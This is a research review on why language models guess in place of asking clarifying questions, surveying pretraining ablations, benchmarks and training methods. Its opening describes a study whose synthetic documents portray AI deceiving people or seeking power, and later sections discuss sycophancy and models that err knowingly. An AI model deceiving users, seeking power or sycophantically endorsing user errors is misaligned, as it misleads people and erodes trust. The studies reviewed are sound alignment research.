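Even if forum text makes a base model hasty, Hubinger's argument about swamping implies that post-training might remove the habit. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly, which is the case Hubinger was discussing. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, including midtraining, and varied only the text about AI.

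One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it by resampling the remaining documents. Two more models were each trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems doing things their developers would not want, such as deceiving people or seeking power, while the other's described AI systems choosing well in similar situations.

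The researchers tested the models on scenarios that offered one acceptable and one misaligned action. They had generated thousands of synthetic documents about each of 2,671 scenarios, and held back another 1,503 to see whether the effect would extend to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
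|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and preference optimization, on 270,000 pairs of responses. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Changing about 1% of the pretraining data therefore had a large effect that persisted through substantial post-training, contrary to the strongest version of Hubinger's argument.

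After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They also report that other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in misalignment. A base model made hastier by forum text would therefore not necessarily become a hastier assistant, so an ablation that stopped before post-training could give the wrong answer.

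Tice and colleagues note that the safety examples in their post-training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training therefore did little to address the measured behaviour directly, which may be why the influence of earlier training lasted. A habit of answering vague requests could last for the same reason.

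These documents differ greatly from forum threads, however. The synthetic documents described what an AI does in situations very like those in the test, and the prompt identified the model as an AI assistant. A forum reply about a broken phone doesn't mention AI. The imitation view is right only if the model carries a human replier's habit over to an assistant without any text connecting the two. The success on held-back scenarios shows some ability to generalise, but all of those scenarios were still about AI.

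Adding 1% of good examples reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the scenarios with matching documents, whereas removing about 9% of the corpus reduced them by 14 points. If conversational habits work the same way, adding threads in which someone asks "which device?" might do more to discourage models from answering confidently when confused than deleting hasty replies would.

### Why benchmark scores can't settle the question

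None of these four studies compared models trained with and without forum text on confabulation, sycophancy or clarifying questions. Tice and colleagues included sycophancy in their scenarios, but they varied text about AI, not forum text. The four studies therefore provide no direct evidence for or against the imitation view.

The knowledge benchmarks the other researchers used don't measure whether a model answers confidently when it is confused, because most of their questions are clear and have one right answer. On MMLU or HellaSwag, the model chooses from a fixed list that doesn't include asking for more information. Forum text could raise these scores by supplying facts about phones and also make the model more likely to guess which phone someone has instead of asking. It could also change how the model converses without changing the scores.

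Longpre and colleagues' set-up is particularly unsuitable for this purpose. Fine-tuning on Natural Questions trains each model to reply with a short answer, which could erase any difference in willingness to ask for clarification. Their test data includes AmbigQA, which has many ambiguous questions, but the score measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answers, so "which one do you mean?" would score close to zero. The test data also includes SQuAD-2, which has questions that its passages don't answer, but the researchers reported only averages across whole categories, which don't show how often a model abstained.

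A better test could still borrow from Wettig and colleagues' method. They judged even their smallest models by how well each predicted a given answer, and the same calculation works for a clarifying question. For a post x, let

m(x) = log P(question | x) − log P(answer | x)

with each term divided by the length of the reply. A higher m means a stronger tendency to ask. Researchers would compute m for vague posts and for versions that name the device and the fault, then take the difference:

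D = m(vague) − m(clear)

D measures whether the model asks when asking is useful. A model that always asked would have a high m on both versions but a D near zero.

Comparing three models would be more informative than simply removing all forum text, because real threads contain many clarifying questions that developers' filters often discard. One model would train on complete threads, another on the same threads stripped of the clarifying questions, and the third on pages about the same topics in other formats. WebOrganizer makes the third set easier to build, because its topic and format labels are nearly independent. If models imitate forum replies, D should be higher for the model trained on complete threads than for the one trained on stripped threads. If the model trained on stripped threads also had a lower D than the model trained on other formats, that would be evidence that filtered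 forum text does harm.

A small version would need only modest computing. Wettig and colleagues' 512 tiny models took about 360 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and each of their larger ones took 183. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours. Small models might not hold a useful conversation, but they would show whether the data changes the odds of asking. Testing the assistant-training view would then require giving larger models identical post-training. If that view is right, all three would end up asking about equally rarely.

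## Whether models notice confusion and answer anyway

A model that answers the post about the update without asking "which device?" may not have detected that the post names no device, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. The small Nvidia model that wrote "I should ask for clarification" but never asked had detected a problem without acting on it. To tell the two failures apart, researchers ask models directly whether a request is clear, or look for signs of the problem in their internal activity, and compare the results with what the models do when simply given the request.

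The scoring and assistant-training views mainly explain why a model would answer despite detecting a gap, since on both views a model gains more by answering than by asking. They explain little about why a model would miss the gap.

The imitation view can explain both failures, since a model can write the usual reply without checking whether a post makes sense. The model was also trained on comments complaining that posts are unclear, so it may call a post unclear when prompted to assess it and still answer it when prompted to reply. Evidence that assistants detect ambiguity and answer anyway therefore doesn't favour any of the three views. Comparing assistants with base models would be more useful. If base models produced clarifying questions about most of the gaps they could detect and assistants didn't, post-training would be the likely cause.

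### Judging a question and answering it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten assistants on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses. In one task, the assistants answered the questions, and another model, GPT-5 nano, checked whether their replies included a clarifying question. In another task, the assistants received a definition of ambiguity, judged whether each question was ambiguous and listed its possible meanings.

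The last two columns of the table show how often each model asked a clarifying question when given an ambiguous question alone and when also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked, question alone | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
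| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but rarely show it. The evidence that models rarely show it is much stronger than the evidence that they recognise it. On average, the models called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 49% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5 14B treated the two groups almost identically, so its judgements barely indicate which questions are ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished the groups best, with a difference of 24 percentage points. Annotators had rewritten some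 questions to have only one meaning, but GPT-4.1 still called about half of these ambiguous. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it defines any question that could refer to different times or contexts as ambiguous.

Still, the models' behaviour doesn't match their own judgements, whether or not those judgements are right. GPT-4o called most of the questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on almost none of them. When models did ask, it was often about questions that didn't need clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%).

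The task called for an answer, which probably discouraged the models from asking questions. A reply that named all three actresses would also count as a plain answer, even though it would serve the user well. The low rates therefore don't show that the models always picked one meaning without mentioning the others.

The Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But six of the ten models became less likely to call ambiguous questions ambiguous, even though the passages should in principle have made the multiple meanings easier to detect. GPT-4o's rate fell from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act mainly as a cue that the question is answerable. For example, a passage listing the cast of the 1982 film would give the model an actress to name and make it less likely to consider the other versions.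 Assistants that search the web before replying could have the same problem.

Su and Cardie blame training that rewards replies people rate as helpful, an explanation close to the assistant-training view. They didn't test it, and all ten models had already been through post-training.

### Meanings that a model doesn't know

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows of only one film can't ask which one the user means, so Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should measure ambiguity relative to the model that has to respond.

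For a question x, let W(x) be the set of all correct answers, one for each meaning. Let M(x) be the correct answers that a particular model can produce:

M(x) = {y in W(x) : the model gives y a non-negligible probability}

W(x) is the same for every model, but M(x) depends on what the model knows. Tang and colleagues propose that a model should abstain if M(x) is empty, answer if it contains one answer, and ask for clarification if it contains two or more.

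To estimate M(x), the set of plausible answers the model knows, the researchers ask the model several times for all plausible answers. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, then answers the rewritten question several times. For example, if the model lists Johansson, writes a question about the 2016 film and reliably answers "Johansson", that answer stays in the set. Larger models generally knew more of the possible answers, but even the strongest one tested fell well short of knowing them all.

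Tang and colleagues also tried giving models only the rule for when to answer, ask or abstain. This gave little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when ambiguity prevents an answer. Working out the set of answers before applying the rule led to better decisions in most settings they tested. A model may therefore be able to produce two answers without considering both when it decides how to reply.

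The rule suits trivia better than support requests, where someone can sensibly ask "which device?" without knowing how to repair any of them. Even for trivia, the rule can mislead users. If a model has information only about the 2016 film, under the rule it should answer "Scarlett Johansson", which is wrong for a user who meant the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M(x) leaves out meanings that a model recognises but can't answer.

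Their distinction also clarifies part of the imitation view. A forum user who has had the same fault on the same phone may answer a vague post without feeling that they are guessing, because only one meaning occurs to them. When a model likewise can think of only one meaning, its confident reply is a failure to detect the ambiguity, and is little evidence of whether training has discouraged it from asking.

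### What people do about ambiguous references

People don't always ask for clarification either. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 dialogues in which one person gives instructions and another places coloured blocks in Minecraft. Expert annotators had marked 24 cases where a word such as "that" could refer to different parts of the conversation, and 16 where a phrase could refer to different objects in the game.

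People almost never asked about these references. Only one of the 24 was near the subject of a later clarifying question, and no builder asked about any of the 16. Many were harmless, as when the architect said "that's perfect" without specifying what was perfect. In other cases the builder acted on a guess. When one architect mentioned "the previous one", the builder chose the wrong block, corrected the mistake and then asked, "like that?"

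The same people often asked about the task itself. The dialogues contain 182 clarifying questions, such as "what color blocks?", and 218 questions checking whether the builder had done the right thing. About three quarters of the dialogues contain at least one clarifying question.

Madge and colleagues then gave language models the conversations up to the ambiguous references. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous objects, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 asked about three. But the researchers had told the models that the builder "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear, and the required reply format had a field for one. The human builders had no such rule, so the results don't show that models are naturally more careful than people.

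Clark and Brennan's idea that partners minimise their joint effort explains the human behaviour well. A builder can place a block in a second, the architect sees it immediately, and removing it takes almost no effort, so acting on a guess is an easy way to check what the architect meant. Testing a guess is much more of a burden when the user has to buy a battery or search for a setting that doesn't exist. People normally seem to check meaning in whatever way takes the least effort, which often doesn't involve a question. A model could therefore learn to act first from ordinary dialogue as well as from forums, but without learning when a wrong guess is easy to undo.

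### Asking when told to, guessing when not

Models are much better at asking when their instructions require it. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) used GPT-4o to write three unclear versions of each of 750 programming tasks, one without the goal, one without necessary conditions and one with vague words in place of technical terms. They gave the resulting 2,250 tasks to eleven coding agents and told them to ask about anything ambiguous and not to guess. The questions in the agents' first replies covered, on average, 77% to 87% of the main points that needed clarification and 54% to 66% of the missing technical details.

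These rates are far higher than Su and Cardie's, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. They suggest that when a model fails to ask about a programming task, it is often able to find the gap.

Li and colleagues found three main ways in which the agents failed with vague terms:

- The agent silently assumes a meaning. Told to "organize" a list by its "id" field, CodeLlama 70B sorted it in ascending order without asking. This was the most common failure when the agent had only one reply.
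- The agent asks a generic question, such as "Can you provide more details?"
- The agent invents a condition, for example by announcing that it will assume the data is sorted.

A generic question suggests that the agent has detected a problem but can't identify it. A stated assumption suggests that the agent has found the gap and chosen how to fill it. Stating an assumption is less of a failure than the classification implies, because the user can correct it. A silent assumption is the hardest to interpret, since it looks the same whether or not the agent considered another meaning. On the same task, GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which order.

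By the end of longer conversations, GPT-5 Coder had obtained 95% of the missing technical details, while two other agents based on GPT-5 had obtained 75% and 40%. The software and instructions around a model may therefore greatly affect how many of these details an agent obtains.

Li and colleagues also found that, without clarification, GPT-4o solved 89% of the clear tasks but only 9% of the unclear ones. This result exaggerates how often guessing fails in ordinary use, because some of the rewritten tasks give no basis for a sensible guess. For example, one task is to take a list of integers and write a function "to process them".

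In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when nobody tells them that information is missing. They split 600 complete instructions into fragments, and a simulated user revealed at most one fragment per message. One conversation begins, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user later reveals that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting might say three hours, but the right answer is five.

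Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. When the models received all the fragments together as a list, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording had done little harm. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of reliability:

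aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the task, but their results varied much more from one conversation to the next. According to Laban and colleagues, models propose complete solutions too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and rely too heavily on their earlier answers.

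Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that an early guess is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasion. On their account, a model can solve the task but misjudges what the user wants. They divide the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

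The sum runs over the user's possible intentions, I. P(I | C) is the probability the model assigns to each intention given C, and P(R | I) is the probability of response R given intention I. When C contains little information, the model responds according to what a typical user would want. The problem persisted in a newer model, GPT-5.2, which scored over 90% with complete instructions but 48.5% with fragments.

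Liu and colleagues then had a second model, the "mediator", rewrite each conversation as one complete request. The assistant received only this request. The mediator followed guidelines that another model had drawn from examples of failed conversations and successful requests. GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%. For GPT-4o mini, the mediator raised the score from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a system that retrieved facts from earlier messages raised it only to 56.5%, so simple forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

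The typical-user account explains the early guesses well but doesn't fully explain the final failures, because the user has normally supplied all the necessary information by the end of these conversations. When Laban and colleagues added a last message that repeated every fragment, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 90.9% it got when it saw only the list. The earlier exchanges evidently kept interfering even after the model had the complete request. The mediator removes those exchanges from the assistant's view, so its success fits either account.

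The imitation view, too, would predict that models guess what a typical user wants. Liu and colleagues attribute the guesses to both pretraining and training for helpfulness, but they don't separate the two. Neither study establishes whether the models detected the missing information before answering.

### Nonsense questions

A clarifying question is little help when a request makes no sense. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests whether models object to such requests, using 100 nonsensical questions that contain real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. In one question, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, the model must divide the variation in a company's quarterly earnings between the font weight of its invoices and the colours of its financial dashboards.

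Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense. Partial recognition means the reply points out some problems but still works within the premise. Arena, a company that compares models, reports the share of replies graded as clear pushback for 88 configurations. The same model can appear more than once, with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows a selection of these configurations.

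| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% |

Some models improved quickly. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before late 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 pushed back clearly on 43% of the questions, less than half of Sonnet 4.6's rate. But newer models are not always better. The chat version of GPT-5.5, added to the project's page, *BullshitBench v2*, on 7 May 2026, pushed back clearly on 34 questions, partly recognized the nonsense in 39 and accepted it in 27. The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models came later, so these scores don't describe the current leaders.

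GPT-5.5's results also show why the headline score is a poor measure of detection. The model recognised at least some of the problem in 73 replies, but only 34 count as clear pushback. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, by the blogger Ashita Orbis, similarly argues from 8,000 replies that the benchmark confuses a model's ability to detect nonsense with its style of response. A model that explains the flaw and then tries to help with a related problem may score lower than one that stops at the flaw, even though some users would prefer the first reply.

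The judges are another possible source of error. They agree on the grade only about 80% of the time, and one of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top-scoring model. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. Su and Cardie found that models call many clear questions ambiguous, so it would be useful to add questions that are odd but sensible.

Even with these faults, a range from 2% to 91% is too wide for grading alone to explain. Differences in pretraining text alone probably can't explain it either, as with guessing rates on AA-Omniscience. Arena suggests that specific training choices account for Claude's lead, which seems likely given how fast Claude's scores rose.

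Imitation could still explain how this behavior starts. If forum readers skip nonsensical posts, then when a model is given a nonsense question in financial terms, the closest examples it has seen are sensible financial questions with answers. It would then answer fluently without detecting the problem, but nobody has tested whether forum text has this effect.

### Whether reasoning helps

Most of the evidence suggests that models that reason at length before replying find fewer of the gaps in a request. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including questions with missing information, false premises or unknown answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, which developers explicitly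 train these models on.

Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so forum text in the pretraining corpus can't be the direct cause of this decline. The scoring view explains the decline more naturally, since training that rewards only right answers favours guessing over abstaining.

At least some of the time, models seem to notice a problem but not say so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This is better evidence of unexpressed recognition than a model's answer to "is this ambiguous?", because that question itself suggests the problem.

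Arena also found that longer reasoning did not reliably increase pushback on nonsense questions, and reduced it in several model families. Arena suggests that the extra effort goes into constructing an answer instead of examining the question. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. Their replies were also 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

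Madge and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from the Minecraft dialogues. Llama 2 13B asked no relevant questions about the 16 ambiguous objects under the ordinary prompt, one when told to think step by step, and three when the prompt also included a worked example. But the worked example shows a builder reasoning that "we must ask a question", so it teaches asking as well as reasoning. All the prompts also required the model to ask a question whenever an instruction might be unclear. Reasoning may help a model work out what to ask when its instructions call for a question. Without such instructions, the model may use its reasoning mostly to produce an answer.

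## Training models to ask questions and challenge premises

An instruction to ask questions works only if somebody remembers to include it, and even then the model may ask about the wrong things. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to decide when to ask, when to answer, and when to tell users that they are mistaken.

### When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question costs the user time, so it should improve the answer by more than it costs. Let a be the chance that the model's best answer succeeds if it replies now, and b the chance that it succeeds after the user has replied to a question. As in the scoring rule for abstaining, a success earns 1 point and a failure loses L, so answering now is worth a − L(1 − a) on average. Asking is worth b − L(1 − b) − c, where c is the cost of the extra turn. The model should ask when

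(b − a)(1 + L) > c

Suppose a model reads "it stopped working after the update" and assigns a 60% probability to "it" being a phone. A fix for the right device works 95% of the time, and a fix for the wrong device never works. The model therefore succeeds 57% of the time if it assumes a phone, and 95% of the time if it asks first. Say a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and the extra turn deducts 0.1. Asking then gains 0.38 × 2, or 0.76 points, which exceeds the deduction, so the model should ask. If the user has mentioned a SIM card and the probability of a phone is 98%, asking gains only 0.019 × 2, or about 0.04 points, so the model should answer. But if a failed fix could wipe the device and loses 10 points, asking gains 0.019 × 11, or about 0.21 points, and the model should ask even at 98%.

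Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and Rao and Daumé used an estimate of it to rank clarifying questions from Stack Exchange. The formula also shows how training can go wrong. Raters who choose before the user has replied can't judge b, which is high only if the user can answer the question and the model can use the reply. If the reward leaves out c, nearly every question looks worthwhile.

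### Judging a question by what happens next

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated the user's reply before deciding which response to prefer. They used trivia questions that annotators had answered differently, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. For each question, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A second model wrote each user's reply to each clarifying question, and a third gave a final answer. They scored each response by the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

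For example, suppose the direct answer suits two of four users, for a score of 0.5. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for three of them scores 0.75, so preference optimization makes the question more likely. If the question helped only two users, the scores would tie and the direct answer would be preferred, so the tie rule works like a very small penalty for asking.

The table shows how closely the final answers matched what the users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. The single-turn preferences come from an existing reward model that scores a response without access to what follows.

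| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, SFT | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, simulated future turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, SFT | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, simulated future turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models that always ask a question scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher when their training simulated the next turns than when it used single-turn preferences. Models that choose whether to ask scored lower, partly because this measure doesn't penalise the extra turn. They also weren't good at recognising ambiguity. The Llama 2 version agreed with annotators about which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. It did somewhat better at identifying clear questions that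 it could already answer (61.9% against 55.4%).

Simulated users may make asking look more useful than it is. Always asking raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on unambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the target answer, but a simulated user who knows the answer can still give a hint that a real user couldn't.

They speculate that models rarely ask clarifying questions because of single-turn labelling. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the single-turn reward model only ranked clarifying questions against each other. A test would have to use the reward model to rank questions against answers, then count how many questions the trained model asked.

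Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, apply preference optimization to whole conversations. Their model simulates ten conversations about a task and is trained to prefer the one that makes an ideal response most probable over the one that makes it least probable. An earlier method trained only on the best conversations, so it had no examples of irrelevant questions to avoid. Dou and Liu report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods.

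### Rewarding questions that recover missing facts

Reinforcement learning can reward each question a model asks as the conversation goes on. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) have a language model remove details from complete exam questions and list what it removed. This list becomes a marking scheme. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure who has acute chest pain. The shortened version mentions only a patient with chest pain and asks for a diagnosis from the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The list contains the patient's age, the medical history, the sudden onset and the details of the ECG.

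A second language model plays the user and judges each turn.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the items | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of the items | +1 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | +1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Still asks on the last turn | −2 |

A three-turn training episode might begin with the model asking, "Can you tell me more?" The judge deducts 0.8 points because the question covers nothing on the list, and the model gets no information about the patient. On its second turn, the model asks for the patient's age, the medical history, when the pain began and what the ECG shows. It earns 1 point for covering all four items, and the simulated user supplies the details. On the last turn, the model gives a diagnosis, and the judge awards another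 point because it matches the hidden answer. In a different attempt, the model might diagnose a heart attack immediately and lose 2 points, even if the diagnosis is correct. Training compares several attempts at the same question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on questions with missing details from 33.2% to 61.5%. GPT-4.1, without the training, scored 49.5%. The share of answers the Qwen model gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Some of the improvement may come from better medical knowledge, because accuracy on complete questions from a medical exam also rose, from 65.3% to 93.6%. The mathematics results are easier to interpret because accuracy on complete problems hardly changed (76.0% to 78.0%), while accuracy on a separate benchmark of problems with missing facts rose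 from 32.0% to 53.9%.

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward for writing tasks that have no single right answer. The model gets an expert's goal and source material, but not the expert's procedure or the required format. It can ask up to five questions, and each earns 1 point if the simulated user would need the hidden text to answer it. GPT-4o then writes the document, and a judge counts how many requirements it meets. The documents met 50% of the requirements on average when an untrained Qwen2.5 model asked the questions, and 65% after training.

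Some of the rewarded questions would be odd for an assistant to ask. When the task was to plan maths lessons, the trained model asked the user how to create a flexible framework that adapts to pupils' engagement. The simulated user can answer because it has the expert's procedure, but a real teacher may be asking for help because they don't know how to do this.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) reward questions about details that matter and that users are likely to have. They had GPT-5 remove information from reports of software problems, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error seemed to matter most, though the uncertainty ranges for the different kinds of information overlapped. They also compared questions that could be answered from the full report with questions that couldn't. Users can usually describe what they saw, but few could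 describe, for example, the internal state of a cache manager.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues' trained 8-billion-parameter model asked 3.0 questions per report, compared with GPT-5's 5.1, and the coding agent solved about 37% of the problems with either model's help. They also found that success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, because extra questions added irrelevant information. They treated a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer, which only approximates what the report's author knew.

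### What models learn from synthetic dialogues and real meetings

Huang and colleagues also tried teaching models to ask by example. They had a language model write conversations in which an assistant uncovers the hidden information. Supervised fine-tuning on these conversations lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.51 to 0.47 and Qwen2.5's from 0.50 to 0.46. But GPT-4o scored 0.57 when it was trained instead on questions that people had asked in real academic, business and policy meetings.

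One possible reason is that the model writing the synthetic conversations had access to the hidden information, whereas the people in the meetings asked questions because they didn't know the answers. The synthetic questions may have depended on details that the trained model would never have, much as a confident forum answer may depend on a comment missing from the training corpus.

The comparison doesn't prove that models learn better from human conversation than from synthetic dialogues, since the researchers used SFT for the synthetic dialogues and direct preference optimization for the meetings. They also selected the turns in which people asked questions. Still, models can learn to ask useful questions from human talk, at least when researchers pick out those questions. Meetings may also be a better source than forums because, as Clark and Brennan's work suggests, a person in the room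 can answer immediately.

### Building examples from disagreement between models

Synthetic data can also help. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, assume that different models will give similar answers to a clear request and different answers to a vague one. They have five models answer each request, group the answers by meaning, and measure the disagreement by its entropy:

E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all five agree, E is 0. If three assume a phone and two a laptop, E is 0.67. The threshold for asking is 0.45, so even a 4–1 split, where E is 0.50, counts as a sign of ambiguity.

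Models can also disagree when a question is clear. Five models might name five different towns as an obscure painter's birthplace, and asking the user wouldn't help. They might also miss an ambiguity by all interpreting "it" as a phone, perhaps because they were trained on similar text. To catch such cases, another model checks the request itself for missing information, and a further model settles any conflict.

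The system then writes three clarifying questions, simulates a reply to each, and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. If the reply to "which device?" brings all five models into agreement, the entropy falls by 0.67. A question about the phone's colour would probably not reduce it at all.

About 10,000 examples made this way were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. On CLAMBER, a general test of when to ask questions, the model decided correctly 65.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the ordinary Qwen3 8B model and 64.2% for an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples. On another test, after SFT alone, the model asked for the right kind of information in 55.2% of cases when the researchers had chosen questions by entropy, but in only 43.1% when they had not.

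### Missing and false premises

Mathematics problems make it easy to check whether a model has asked for the right information. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, removed one necessary quantity from each of 1,368 school problems. They told models to answer if possible and otherwise to ask for what was missing.

In one problem, Axel has 50 silver pesos, and Anna has twice as many silver pesos as Axel and 40 more gold pesos than he does. The problem omits how many gold pesos Axel has. Before this training, Qwen3 8B asked whether gold and silver pesos were worth the same, which didn't help, and then answered 150. After training, it asked how many gold pesos Axel had. The reply was 80, which leads to the correct combined total of 350.

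The researchers trained models with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 point for a correct final answer, half a point for asking about an incomplete problem, and minus half a point for asking about a complete one. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 0.15% to 73.98% on the incomplete problems after both kinds of training. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 44.9% to 85.5% with reinforcement learning alone.

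Both figures are for models that write out their reasoning first. Before training, the larger model did better without this reasoning, scoring 55.6%. After reinforcement learning, reasoning raised the score from 81.7% to 85.5%. Reasoning models may therefore do poorly on unanswerable questions because of what developers reward them for, and not because of a limit of reasoning itself.

Training a model to correct false premises seems harder than training it to ask for missing details. Zhao and colleagues took complete questions, added confident but wrong claims, and rewarded a second Qwen2.5 model for addressing them. The share of answers the model gave after correcting every false claim rose from 18.8% to 89.4%, but its accuracy rose only from 44.3% to 54.8%. It also asked at least one needless question in 46.3% of the conversations. The model they had trained only on missing details reached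 a higher accuracy, 62.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% without either kind of training. Learning to challenge false claims evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can work out the right answer.

### Training models not to follow a user's mistake

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train against sycophancy. They found that models would agree with a user's incorrect sum even though they could recognise it as wrong. To counter this, they used public language tasks to build training examples in which the user's opinion gave no clue to the right answer.

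In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use a model's own responses to correct it. They ask the model a question, save its response, and then add a sentence to the question in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the altered question. In a variant, they train the model to match its internal activations on the original question instead of its words.

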